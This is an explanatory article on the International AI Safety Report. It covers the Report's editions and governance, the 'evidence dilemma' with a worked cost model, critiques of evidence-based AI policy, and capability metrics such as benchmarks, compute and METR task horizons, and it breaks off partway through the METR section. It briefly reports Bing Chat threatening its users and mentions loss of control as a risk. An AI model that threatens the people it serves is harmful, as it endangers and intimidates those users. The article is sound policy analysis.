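# How the International AI Safety Report tracks AI risks when evidence is scarce

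## What the Report is and how each edition is made

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, from drafting a letter to writing software. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose, and how well existing methods manage those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, chairs it. The Report is written for policymakers, who face what it calls an "evidence dilemma". They can act early on weak evidence, or wait for better evidence and leave society exposed in the meantime.

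The series began with the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments there agreed to support a shared scientific report, and the UK commissioned Bengio to chair it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice on the project's procedures. In *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, named the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the inspiration. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, but the experts who write the AI report have full discretion over its content.

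### The publications so far

Each of the longer publications came out in time for an international AI summit. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) presented interim findings at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came out days before the Paris summit. Two Key Updates, which are short reports between full editions, followed in autumn 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered capabilities and risks. *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered safeguards and risk management; the Australian Department of Industry's page *Second key update* (2025) dates it to 25 November. The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was written for a summit in India and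 released on 3 February (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026).

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critical response to the 2025 edition, puts that edition at nearly 300 pages. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview with the Chair, puts the next full edition at 220 pages.

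| Publication | Published | Evidence cut-off | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | – | 75 experts; about 90 pages before the references |
| 2025 edition | 29 January 2025 | 5 December 2024 | 96 experts; nearly 300 pages |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | – | 18 writers; roughly 20 pages before the references |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | – | 13 writers; somewhat shorter than the first |
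| 2026 edition | 3 February 2026 | evidence "published before December 2025" | over 100 experts; 220 pages |

No further edition or Key Update seems to have followed by early October 2026, which makes the newest evidence in the series about ten months old. (Bengio has meanwhile taken on a second role as co-chair of a UN scientific panel on AI, which released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, as Xinhua reported in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).)

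### Who writes it, and who comments

A little over 30 people drafted the 2026 edition, under Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. The figure of "over 100 experts" also includes advisers and a panel of government nominees.

Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. For the 2025 edition, 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated a member. Some nominees were academics and others were officials, including the chief scientific adviser of Britain's technology department and someone from the US Department of Commerce. In the interim report, Bengio thanked the panel for "initially shaping the report's scope" and for later commenting on the full draft. By 2026 the published description of its role was narrower, "technical feedback only". Members also have a duty to promote the findings in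 their own countries after publication, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* list of panel members.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nominating nations, down from 30. A comparison with the earlier list shows that the United States is no longer included.

The 2026 edition went through two rounds of review. Outside specialists first read early drafts of the parts in their field. A consolidated draft then went to the panel, a group of Senior Advisers, companies and civil society organisations. The Senior Advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, who have publicly expressed very different views on how dangerous AI is. The company reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which can therefore comment on how the Report assesses their own products. They have no veto, since the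 writers take up comments "where appropriate".

AI companies probably influence the Report more through the evidence than through the comments, because they run many of the tests themselves. To flag such evidence, the writers put an asterisk on every reference that an AI company published and on every preprint with at least half its authors at for-profit AI companies. In the First Key Update, for example, Bengio and colleagues described how three developers had released models with stronger safeguards against weapons misuse, and every source for that passage has an asterisk.

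The British government is also more involved in the project than readers might expect from the word "independent". It commissioned the work, and the Crown owns the copyright. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, provides much of the secretariat, and Mila provides the rest. But Bengio wrote in the 2025 foreword that the government had agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists, and each publication carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government.

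None of the publications makes specific policy recommendations. The stated reason is that the writers synthesise evidence and policymakers decide what to do with it. Another likely reason is practical, since China, Saudi Arabia, France and Brazil all nominate panel members, and it is hard to imagine recommended laws that would suit all of them. The experts also wrote in 2025 that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Bengio keeps to this division of roles in public. He told Transformer that the slow progress on managing risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers", and when he then argued for an international agreement, he spoke as a researcher, not as Chair.

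The rule against making recommendations is not absolute. In the 2026 chapter on future capabilities, Bengio and colleagues called contingency planning across several scenarios "essential", which is very general advice. Someone also has to choose what the Report covers. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* objects that the 2025 edition concentrates on technical approaches to reducing risk, and that an AI system's reliability is different from its safety. A reader who accepts that objection will find the Report's selection of options slanted, even though it recommends none of them.

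### The o3 note and the origin of the Key Updates

Writing on the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced early test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. On some of them it outperformed many human experts. As a result, the edition's account of what AI could do was out of date more than a month before publication.

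Bengio dealt with this by adding a Chair's note near the front, with a chart of scores on four tests from June 2023 to December 2024. He wrote that o3 had reached a level on one abstract reasoning test that he had until recently thought out of reach. He put part of the gain down to "inference scaling", which means giving a model more computing power while it works on a problem. That makes a model more expensive to use, but he pointed to R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as a sign that costs could come down. Evidence of cyber and biological risk had previously grown as models got better at programming and science, so the o3 scores plausibly mattered for both risks. But the public had no information on how o3 performed outside tests, and Bengio could neither confirm nor rule out major new risks. He asked readers of the risk assessments to keep in mind that AI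 had become more capable since the experts wrote them.

The assessments stayed the same. Readers got only an added warning and a chart, and the o3 scores on the chart were early results that the developer had shared about an unreleased model. It would be unfair to blame the writers, since any document with 96 contributors and dozens of reviewing organisations will need some weeks between its last evidence and its release. For the 2026 edition, that gap was about nine weeks.

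The Key Updates were meant to address this problem. Bengio opened the first one by writing that AI "is moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", and that significant changes can happen within months and sometimes weeks. The authors made the same case in an opinion piece for Transformer.

Key Updates are only a partial remedy, because they cover only the areas where the writers see especially significant change. The first had sections on biological risk, cyberattacks, AI companions, the labour market and the monitoring of AI systems. It had none on deepfake fraud, so a reader following that subject had to wait for February 2026. After January 2025, nothing was published for more than eight months, then three publications appeared in under four months, and apparently none have appeared since. Readers therefore cannot learn from the series how a given risk stood in, say,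 June 2025.

### How the 2026 edition lays out a risk

The 2026 edition has eight sections on individual risks, grouped into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks (those that arise from the widespread use of AI across society). Bengio and colleagues used the same template for all eight, and the section on AI-generated content and crime is a typical example.

The section on the use of AI to defraud, blackmail or humiliate people opens with a "Key information" box, which summarises the section in a few points, including what has changed since the January 2025 edition and the main difficulties for policymakers. The body then describes how people use AI in these ways and which cases researchers have documented. The standard headings follow. "Updates" gives new findings since the last edition. "Evidence gaps" sets out what nobody knows yet, in this case how common the harm is, since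 most of the evidence comes from databases of reported incidents and little of it from surveys of whole populations. "Mitigations" covers the countermeasures and how well they work. "Challenges for policymakers" explains what makes a decision hard, such as victims who do not report and detection tools that lag behind, but does not recommend a decision.

Readers who want to follow a risk over time will naturally look under the "Updates" heading, but the evidence there doesn't always show change. The update in this section begins with the claim that AI-generated content has become harder to tell from the real thing. Its support includes a study in which people mistook a model's text for a human's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation, and another in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases. Neither figure comes with an earlier value from the same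 test, so they don't show that detection has become harder. The claim may well be right, and anyone who has compared AI images from 2022 and 2025 will find it easy to believe, but it rests more on the writers' judgement than the percentages suggest.

### Signals, harms and series

That example points to a distinction the template does not make, between leading signals and observed harm as evidence about a risk. Leading signals are measurements that may change before any harm occurs, such as a model's score on a test of a dangerous skill. Observed harm is documented damage, such as the cases in the 2026 edition where executives transferred millions to fraudsters. Either kind of evidence can form an indicator series if somebody measures the same quantity repeatedly by a stated method, so that values from different dates are comparable. The length of software task that AI agents can complete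 is a leading signal tracked by such a series. For observed harm, the OECD's monthly count of reported incidents involving AI-generated content comes close, though the count can also rise because people report more.

Some evidence falls in between. AI companies report that state-linked hackers use AI models to translate technical material and analyse known software flaws. These reports describe actual use by attackers, which a test score does not, but they don't measure how much damage the AI added. A leading signal is useful only if the test is relevant to the harm, and that relevance is often disputed.

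The Report itself sorts whole risks by the state of their evidence. In the interim report, Bengio and colleagues separated harms that AI can already cause, such as scams, biased decisions and privacy violations, from risks that "could emerge": large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control over AI. The 2025 edition called the first group "well established" and described the evidence for the second as "gradually emerging". The 2026 edition distinguished risks that are already materialising, with documented harms, from others that remain uncertain but could be severe.

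This sorting does show change over time. Hacking was on the "could emerge" list in May 2024, and the February 2026 edition reported that criminals and state-associated attackers were actively using general-purpose AI in their operations. But the sorting is very coarse, because each risk gets a single label. Every edition treats biological weapons as an uncertain risk, which is fair to say of the harm but describes the warning signs poorly, since by 2025 several developers had test results worrying enough that they added safeguards before release. The 2026 edition also has a narrower scope, so it drops the sections on bias and privacy, two of the interim report's examples of present harm.

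The Report has no formal indicator scheme, though it uses some of the vocabulary. In the 2026 chapter on future capabilities, Bengio and colleagues advised policymakers to "monitor concrete indicators", such as evaluations on real-world tasks, the rate of algorithmic innovation and the appearance of qualitatively new capabilities. They attached no unit, baseline or threshold to any of these. The First Key Update uses the phrase "early warning sign" to report Google DeepMind's assessment of one of its own models. The 2026 edition covers capabilities, risks and risk management, but no chapter or annex sets out a list of quantities to measure again in the next edition. Nor does the Report divide its evidence into leading signals and observed harms, so readers have to make that distinction themselves.

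Bengio and colleagues counted their own work among the "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field". The Second Key Update named the shortage of shared metrics as one reason why nobody can yet tell how well safeguards perform over time.

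## The evidence dilemma: the argument for and against acting early

The Report exists because of the evidence dilemma. If governments could wait for good measurements of AI risks before legislating, they would have little use for a regular review of uncertain findings. Both full editions state the argument in about a paragraph, but it rests on several assumptions, some better supported than others.

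### The premises

AI capabilities sometimes improve quickly and in ways that experts did not expect. Many risks depend on those capabilities, so some can also "emerge in leaps", as Bengio put it in 2025. The faster a risk emerges, the harder it is to manage afterward and the more useful it is to prepare. But while the evidence is incomplete, nobody can be sure whether the risk will emerge or already has.

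A government that acts early may adopt measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. If it waits, society may be unprepared, and after a sudden enough leap in AI capabilities it may be impossible to reduce the risk at all.

The argument shows that acting early and waiting both have drawbacks, but not which drawbacks are worse, so it does not establish that governments should act early. A reader who thinks that leaps are rare can accept all of it and still prefer to wait.

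In the 2025 executive summary, Bengio's example of a leap in risk is academic cheating with general-purpose AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. The passage gives no figures or source, but the speed is plausible because ChatGPT had over 100 million users within two months of its launch. A school that looked for evidence of AI cheating in the summer of 2022 would have found almost none, and by the following summer it would have been too late to prepare.

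Still, cheating is a special case because a student needs only the chatbot, so a new capability can cause harm almost immediately. Someone planning a biological attack also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so a large gain in AI capability may not produce a similar increase in harm. Schools could also adapt afterwards by changing how they examine students. The example therefore supports the premise about speed but is little evidence about irreversible harms.

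### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The 2026 edition keeps the structure of the argument and changes the wording in ways that matter.

The International AI Safety Report described more serious risks of acting early in 2026 than in 2025. The 2025 edition warned that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary". In 2026, Bengio and colleagues warned of "entrenching ineffective interventions" in the executive summary and of interventions that are "ineffective or even harmful" in the introduction. Unnecessary measures waste money. Entrenchment is more serious because a measure stays in force after people have seen that it doesn't work, and it may keep a better one from replacing it.

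The 2026 report describes the costs of waiting more vaguely than the 2025 report did. Its passages on the dilemma no longer warn that delay could make mitigation impossible. They say instead that society is "vulnerable" to various risks or to "potentially serious negative impacts". Both changes make early action look somewhat less attractive, and a policymaker who read only the 2026 wording would probably be a little more cautious about regulating. But the report doesn't explain the changes, and the choice of adjectives may not mean much in a text with so many reviewers.

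The reports also differ on the cause of the dilemma. The 2025 report attributed it to the pace and unpredictability of AI progress, while the 2026 report traced it mainly to gaps in scientific understanding and information asymmetries. One scientific gap is that researchers cannot reliably explain why a model produces a given output. The information asymmetries arise because developers know things that outsiders don't, such as what data went into training, which safety problems came up during development, and how a model performed on internal tests. Outsiders can rarely check by building their own version, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

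This is an improvement, because the two sources call for different responses. Governments can't make researchers understand neural networks by next year, but where the dilemma comes from secrecy, they can reduce it by requiring companies to hand over test results they already have. The best-known criticism of the framing starts from this point.

### A worked example

The argument is easier to test with numbers. The ones here are invented for illustration and do not describe any real AI risk.

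A government can adopt a safety measure now at a cost of *C* = 20. The risk it addresses is real with probability *p* = 0.1, and the harm, if it occurs, causes a loss of *L* = 1000. If the government instead waits until the evidence is clear, it pays for the measure only if the risk is real, but the harm then has probability *q* of arriving before the measure is in place. Assume at first that the measure always works if it is in place in time.

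Acting now costs 20. The expected cost of waiting is

*p*(*qL* + (1 − *q*)*C*).

The part in brackets is the expected cost if the risk is real, since the government either suffers the loss or responds in time and pays for the measure. With *q* = 0.3, the expected cost of waiting is 0.1 × (300 + 14) = 31.4, so acting is cheaper. With *q* = 0.1, it is 0.1 × (100 + 18) = 11.8, so waiting is cheaper.

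Now suppose the early measure works only half the time, and when it fails, the government faces the same expected cost as if it had waited. With *q* = 0.3, the expected cost of acting early is then 20 + 0.5 × 31.4 = 35.7, so waiting, at 31.4, is cheaper again.

| Assumptions | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure always works, *q* = 0.3 | 20 | 31.4 | Acting |
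| Measure always works, *q* = 0.1 | 20 | 11.8 | Waiting |
| Measure works half the time, *q* = 0.3 | 35.7 | 31.4 | Waiting |

The reversal between the first two rows comes entirely from timing. Two people can agree on how likely the risk is and how bad it would be, and still disagree about what to do because one of them expects more warning. The better choice changes at a *q* of about 0.18. The chance that the danger is real at all, *p*, stays constant here, although public arguments about AI tend to focus on it. Leaps matter so much to the Report's argument because a risk that emerges in a leap has a high *q*.

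The risk is the same in the first and third rows, and only the measure's chance of working differs. With these numbers, the measure has to work at least 64% of the time to be worth adopting early. So evidence about whether safeguards work can matter as much as evidence about the danger, and someone can oppose an early measure without thinking the danger is small.

The same model can represent the 2026 wording about entrenchment. Suppose a failed measure also blocks the later response, perhaps because lawmakers consider the matter settled. Each failure then exposes society to the full expected loss, *pL* = 100, and acting costs 20 + 0.5 × 100 = 70, more than twice the cost of waiting. For acting to be better than waiting, the measure would need to work almost 89% of the time.

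Among other simplifications, the model assumes that a timely response always succeeds, and it leaves out who bears the costs. In practice, AI companies would bear much of *C*, while much of *L* would fall on people who have no connection with them. A company can therefore prefer to wait even when acting would be better for society as a whole.

### Two partial ways out

Governments have options besides acting now or waiting for proof. In 2025, Bengio described two kinds that "may reduce this dilemma". Some trigger specific safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears. Others require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model.

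A rule that triggers safety measures when a model reaches a certain capability is often called an if-then commitment. Its designers specify the dangerous capability, a test for it, and a response that follows automatically if the model is found to have it. In an example from the 2026 edition, if a model can meaningfully help novices make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, its developer strengthens security, restricts how people can use the model and monitors its use in real time. Several AI companies have built their safety frameworks around triggers like this.

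Some developers set an early warning somewhat below the dangerous level. The gap matters because safeguards take time to build, and models can improve further in the meantime.

This approach is attractive partly for political reasons, because people who disagree about whether a danger will arrive in two years or twenty can agree today on what to do if a test detects it. Sceptics can accept the plan because they expect never to have to carry out the response, and people who are worried can accept it because they know the response is ready.

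In the worked example, a trigger lets the government pay the 20 only when the alarm goes off, and *q* becomes the share of real dangers that the alarm misses or catches too late. A perfect alarm would reduce the expected cost to 2. An alarm that misses one real danger in five brings it to 21.6, slightly more than acting straight away, even before counting false alarms. A trigger therefore needs a reliable test, but Bengio and colleagues described an evaluation gap in 2026, meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in the real world. Somebody also has to set the threshold, and a person who fears acting too late will want it lower than a person who fears acting for nothing. The original disagreement remains, but it is smaller and more technical, which is probably still progress.

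If developers must provide evidence of safety before release, they have to hold back a model with unclear test results until they have made a case for it, whereas a trigger would let them release it as normal. The document that makes this case is usually called a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. Requiring one deals with secrecy better than a trigger does because it puts the work on the developers, who have the information.

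Requiring developers to show that a model is safe before release deals less well with the scientific gaps. In 2025 Bengio wrote that computer scientists cannot guarantee that a given AI system will not behave in a particular way. If regulators demanded strong proof, few capable models could pass. If they accepted weaker evidence, they would still have to judge thin evidence, though the developer would have to make its case first. A check before release also does not address what happens inside the company before then, and leading developers have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell.

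In practice, the two approaches have started to merge. The companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 did so because they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. These thresholds were officially triggers, but a strict trigger would have required evidence that the models had crossed them.

### The case against acting early

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) disagree with much of the case for waiting for more evidence before regulating AI, but their paper, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, collects statements from a range of its supporters. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the Californian AI bill SB 1047, he argued that regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, who also opposed the bill, wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado,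 a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants no new rules until people understand AI's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called it meaningless to estimate the probability of harm from artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that would match people at nearly all mental work. "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions," they wrote. They also argued against the precautionary principle, the idea that a serious possible harm justifies action before there is proof.

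These people do not share one position, but their points fit together into a strong argument. The worked example assumed a probability of *p* = 0.1 without evidence. With *p* = 0.01, the expected loss from waiting is about 3 instead of 31.4, and acting looks foolish. If the catastrophe is then assumed to be ten times worse, the expected loss rises to about 30 and acting looks wise again. No data constrain either assumption. And since the imagined loss from a catastrophe has no obvious upper limit, this sort of arithmetic will tend to favour measures with certain costs against any danger that someone can describe vividly enough.

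Sceptics also question whether early measures would work, and the Report gives them some support. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management remains limited. They also described how some rules use the amount of computing power spent on training to decide which models need extra care. Such a threshold misses gains from inference scaling, which helped to produce the o3 scores. Legislatures that chose it used the best information they had, but the technology changed. Major laws take years to draft and implement, while the best models improve from month to month, so many early rules will probably fit badly by the time they apply. Companies that have already paid to comply may then defend the old rules against newcomers, which could make mistakes harder to correct.

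While governments wait, AI companies remain subject to tort, contract and criminal law, though it is unclear how well liability rules fit general-purpose AI. On this view, waiting also gives governments more information, because each year of ordinary use shows which harms occur and which were only theoretical.

The argument for waiting is strongest against rules that are expensive, hard to undo and aimed at loosely described dangers. It has two weaknesses. First, a lack of past data supports a low estimate of the risk no more than a high one. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that those successes helped engineers disregard warnings. Second, the argument assumes that waiting produces information, which happens only if somebody collects and publishes it.

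### Policy that produces evidence

In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes became hostile and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on its cause. Although the incident was public, outside researchers learned much less from it than they could have.

The paper uses this case to argue that the available evidence is biased, so a government that relies on it will systematically neglect some risks. Companies disclose information selectively. Researchers study what is easy to measure, so they examine a model's openly offensive statements more than its subtler prejudices. Unprecedented harms, by definition, have no record. The companies that regulation would affect also conduct or fund much of the research.

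Casper and colleagues also note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by calling for more evidence. The paper sets quotations from those debates beside a recent one about AI to show how alike they sound. The comparison is effective rhetoric, but it proves less than it seems to, because an argument that industries have used dishonestly can still be correct when the evidence really is thin.

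In a better example from the paper, Jacob Helberg, a senior adviser at a Stanford centre on geopolitics and technology, said there had been no "massive evidence" of AI discrimination. Yet biased outputs were already on Bengio's 2025 list of well-established harms. If documented harms don't meet the standard, the standard has risen, and it is fair to ask whether any evidence would meet it.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on a food ingredient does for food producers. Process regulation governs how they do it, as a nutrition labeling requirement does. The paper concedes that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not necessarily a decisive one. But it treats limited understanding as a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce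 the missing evidence.

The paper lists 15 measures of this type. For instance, developers might have to register their most advanced models with the government, commission independent risk assessments, report serious incidents and publish redacted versions of their safety documents. Whistleblowers would have legal protection. By the paper's count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures as of February 2025. Britain, Canada and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute for AI.

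Suppose that, in the worked example, reporting rules cost 2 and give enough warning to lower *q* from 0.3 to 0.1. The total cost is then 2 + 11.8 = 13.8, which is less than acting at once (20) and much less than waiting without the rules (31.4). The rules would remain the lowest-cost option as long as they cost less than about 8. Because they make waiting safer, a person who wants to wait for evidence has good reason to support them, even though the rules don't prevent any harm themselves.

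One objection is that the measures would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the burden is lighter than that of substantive rules and that large companies have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. Another objection is that reporting leads to stricter regulation later. They reply that it would do so only if the information persuaded lawmakers, and that this is how evidence-based policy should work.

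Both replies are reasonable, but process and substance are harder to separate than the paper suggests. One of the 15 measures would let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors. Another passage welcomes the prospect that companies will be more careful because their documents are open to discovery in lawsuits. A company that expects its documents to be used in court will change what it builds as well as what it writes down. That may be desirable, but it means that such rules require more than paperwork, and the argument for adopting them on limited evidence is weaker for the measures with the most serious legal consequences.

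The two camps also disagree less than the tone implies. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others, asks for a high standard of evidence only where policy is "highly committal". It also supports incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and colleagues complain that it did not say what regulators should do to bring these about, and that five of its seventeen authors had industry affiliations which it did not originally disclose. The remaining dispute is mostly over whether governments should make evidence-gathering compulsory now. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor all belong to the Report's own writing group, so its cautious wording on the dilemma may partly reflect how far they can agree.

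Bengio and colleagues report in the 2026 edition that China, the EU and the United States have called for measures to speed up the production of evidence and have started to implement some. California's SB 53, for example, sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to the report, it is too early to tell how useful these measures will be.

### Safety beyond the model, and resilience

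More evidence helps only if it is about what determines safety. Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that safety is a property of a whole system of people, organisations and machines, so no test of a model can establish it. Aviation is safe even though weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. Conversely, a facial recognition system can work perfectly and still do serious harm when used by someone who wants to persecute a group.

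Dobbe does not discuss the evidence dilemma at length, but his position implies that some dangers don't involve one. If developers already know that their models invent facts, errors in a hospital that relies on one are foreseeable, and nobody needs to count injured patients before acting. His position also adds an option that is easy to overlook when choosing between early and late measures. In a safety-critical setting, an organisation can use a simpler system that engineers can analyse instead of general-purpose AI. He warns that safeguards added to a finished model may be "too little too late".

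This works well where someone is in charge of the setting, such as a hospital or an airline. It helps less against a criminal who uses a public chatbot to write malicious code, because no one designs or supervises that system as a whole. In such cases, Dobbe's view is probably useful mainly as a reminder that defences can be placed outside the model. The 2026 edition similarly mentions controls on the materials needed for a biological attack.

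Such defences are part of what Bengio and colleagues call societal resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. Their examples include stronger critical infrastructure, tools to detect AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to new threats. In the worked example, resilience lowers the loss, *L*. If it halves *L* to 500, the cost of waiting at *q* = 0.3 falls from 31.4 to 16.4. Waiting then costs less than acting, as long as the resilience itself costs less than 3.6.

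That is a tight budget for something as expensive as infrastructure. But stronger infrastructure also protects against ordinary hackers and accidents, so reducing AI risk doesn't have to justify the whole cost. This makes resilience unusually easy to support for people who distrust every estimate of *p*. Resilience helps much less against harms from which society could not recover, and people still disagree about whether to act early on those.

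## AI capabilities: task length, benchmarks and computing power

The case for acting early depends on how fast AI capabilities improve and whether they improve in leaps. Most of the Report's regular figures concern capabilities: scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), the computing power used to train models, the length of task that AI agents can complete, and the revenue of AI companies. These are all leading signals, and fairly distant ones, since a high score in mathematics is not itself harmful.

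The Report takes all of these numbers from other organisations. In the 2026 edition, the charts of benchmark scores, training compute and revenue come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that gathers data on AI development. The chart of task lengths comes from METR, which tests how well AI agents work without supervision. If either group changes its method, the Report's figures change too.

### Benchmarks that wear out

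The Chair's note in the 2025 edition charted FrontierMath, ARC-AGI, AIME 2024 and SWE-bench. A year later, the main benchmark chart still included FrontierMath and SWE-bench, but no longer included ARC-AGI or AIME. It used SWE-bench Verified, a higher-quality subset of the original SWE-bench problems.

| Benchmark | What it tests | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Unpublished, very hard mathematics | On the Chair's chart | On the main chart; under 2% at its 2024 release, about 25% for GPT-5 |
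| SWE-bench | Real programming problems | On the Chair's chart; best score on a subset rose from 22% to 45% between April and August 2024 | On the main chart, as SWE-bench Verified |
| ARC-AGI | Abstract reasoning | On the Chair's chart | Not on the main chart |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | On the Chair's chart | Only on a chart about inference scaling |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions | Own chart; 33% in June 2023, 70% in September 2024 | On the main chart; over 80% |
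| MATH | Mathematical word problems | About 5% in 2021, 94.8% three years later | On the main chart |

ARC-AGI is the most surprising omission from the 2026 chart. o3's result on this abstract reasoning test had astonished Bengio, but readers can't see how later models scored on it.

A benchmark is informative only while the best scores are well away from both 0% and 100%. That period lasted about three years for MATH. By late 2024, OpenAI's o1 had matched a gold medallist's score on it, so the line on the 2026 chart had almost no room left to rise. The line still shows how much reasoning models helped when they arrived, but it can't show anything about 2025.

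Undergraduate exam questions can no longer show much progress in AI because scores are already close to the maximum. Bengio reported average scores above 92% in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues reported scores over 90% in 2026. Treating these figures as a trend would wrongly suggest that AI had stopped improving or got slightly worse.

Replacing outdated tests is better than keeping them, but each replacement starts a new data series, and the choice of test affects how fast progress appears. Both editions list the lack of a comprehensive, regularly updated overview of AI capabilities as an evidence gap, so the problem did not noticeably shrink between them.

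### Computing power and money

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, isn't capped at 100% as benchmark scores are, so it should be better for tracking long-run trends. In 2025, Bengio estimated that it was growing about fourfold a year, and in 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated about fivefold.

The increase from the 2025 figure to the 2026 figure probably reflects a switch to an estimate for a different group of models or a different period, rather than faster growth. The 2025 figure described notable models since 2010, while the 2026 figure is for "the most compute-intensive models". For one more year of data to raise a 14-year average from fourfold to fivefold a year, compute would have had to grow more than a hundredfold in that year.

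Both figures are also estimates, because companies often keep the true values secret. The values in the 2025 chart were expected to be off by up to a factor of two, or up to a factor of five for recent models with undisclosed details, such as GPT-4. At the 2026 growth rate, a factor of five equals a year of growth.

The 2026 chapter on future capabilities gives two different projections for how much the compute behind the largest models could grow by 2030: 125-fold in the summary box and, if the trend continues, roughly 3,000-fold in the main text. The two passages may count from different years, since growth of five times a year gives 5³ = 125 over three years and 5⁵ = 3,125 over five. Or the smaller figure may allow for a slowdown, since 125-fold growth over five years would be about 2.6 times a year. Bengio and colleagues don't explain the difference, and a version dated 24 February 2026,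 three weeks after the release, still contains both figures.

The chapter's technical supplement has a third figure, 10,000-fold growth in training compute between GPT-4 and 2030. This figure also appears in the 2025 edition and fits the older rate of fourfold growth a year. At fivefold growth a year, training compute would pass that mark around the end of 2028. The figures are all consistent with the broad message that compute could keep growing very fast, but a regulator who wants to know which models will be unusually large in 2030 gets answers that differ by a factor of 25.

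Other inputs have similar problems. The estimated power needs of the largest training run in 2030 rose from 1–5 gigawatts in the 2025 edition to 4–16 gigawatts in the next. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability. The best estimate is a factor of about three each year, though the evidence is consistent with anything from two to six. Bengio and colleagues wrote that at the top of this range, models could need 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. But a sixfold reduction each year would compound to a factor of about 1,300 in only four years, so their range fits the lower estimates better.

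Even with perfect data, training compute would be a weaker guide to capabilities than it once was. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on a range of benchmarks. Much of the improvement in models now comes from training after the first stage and from inference scaling. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as expected for its size, which suggests that technical gains don't always justify their cost.

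AI companies' revenue is worth tracking because if it doesn't keep up with the cost of compute, they may cut their spending, which would slow the growth in compute. According to Bengio and colleagues, the compute for a leading training run costs about $500 million, and the next generation may cost $1–10 billion. Their chart of annualised revenue starts in 2023. The 2025 chapter on future capabilities had no such chart, and instead charted the falling price of using AI. Revenue is easier to interpret than a benchmark score because customers are paying for something they want. But the figures are estimates, and a company can earn more by gaining users even if its models don't improve.

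### How METR measures task length

A score of 45% on a programming test means little to someone who hasn't seen the test. METR's time horizon converts such scores into human working time. The 2026 report is the first full edition to include this measure, because METR only published the method in March 2025.

METR starts with a suite of about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If nobody attempts or completes a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take.

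An AI agent then attempts every task several times, usually six to eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results that predicts the chance of success from the human time *t*. In a slightly rearranged form, the formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

The fit chooses *h* and *β* separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving for an 80% chance gives

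80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

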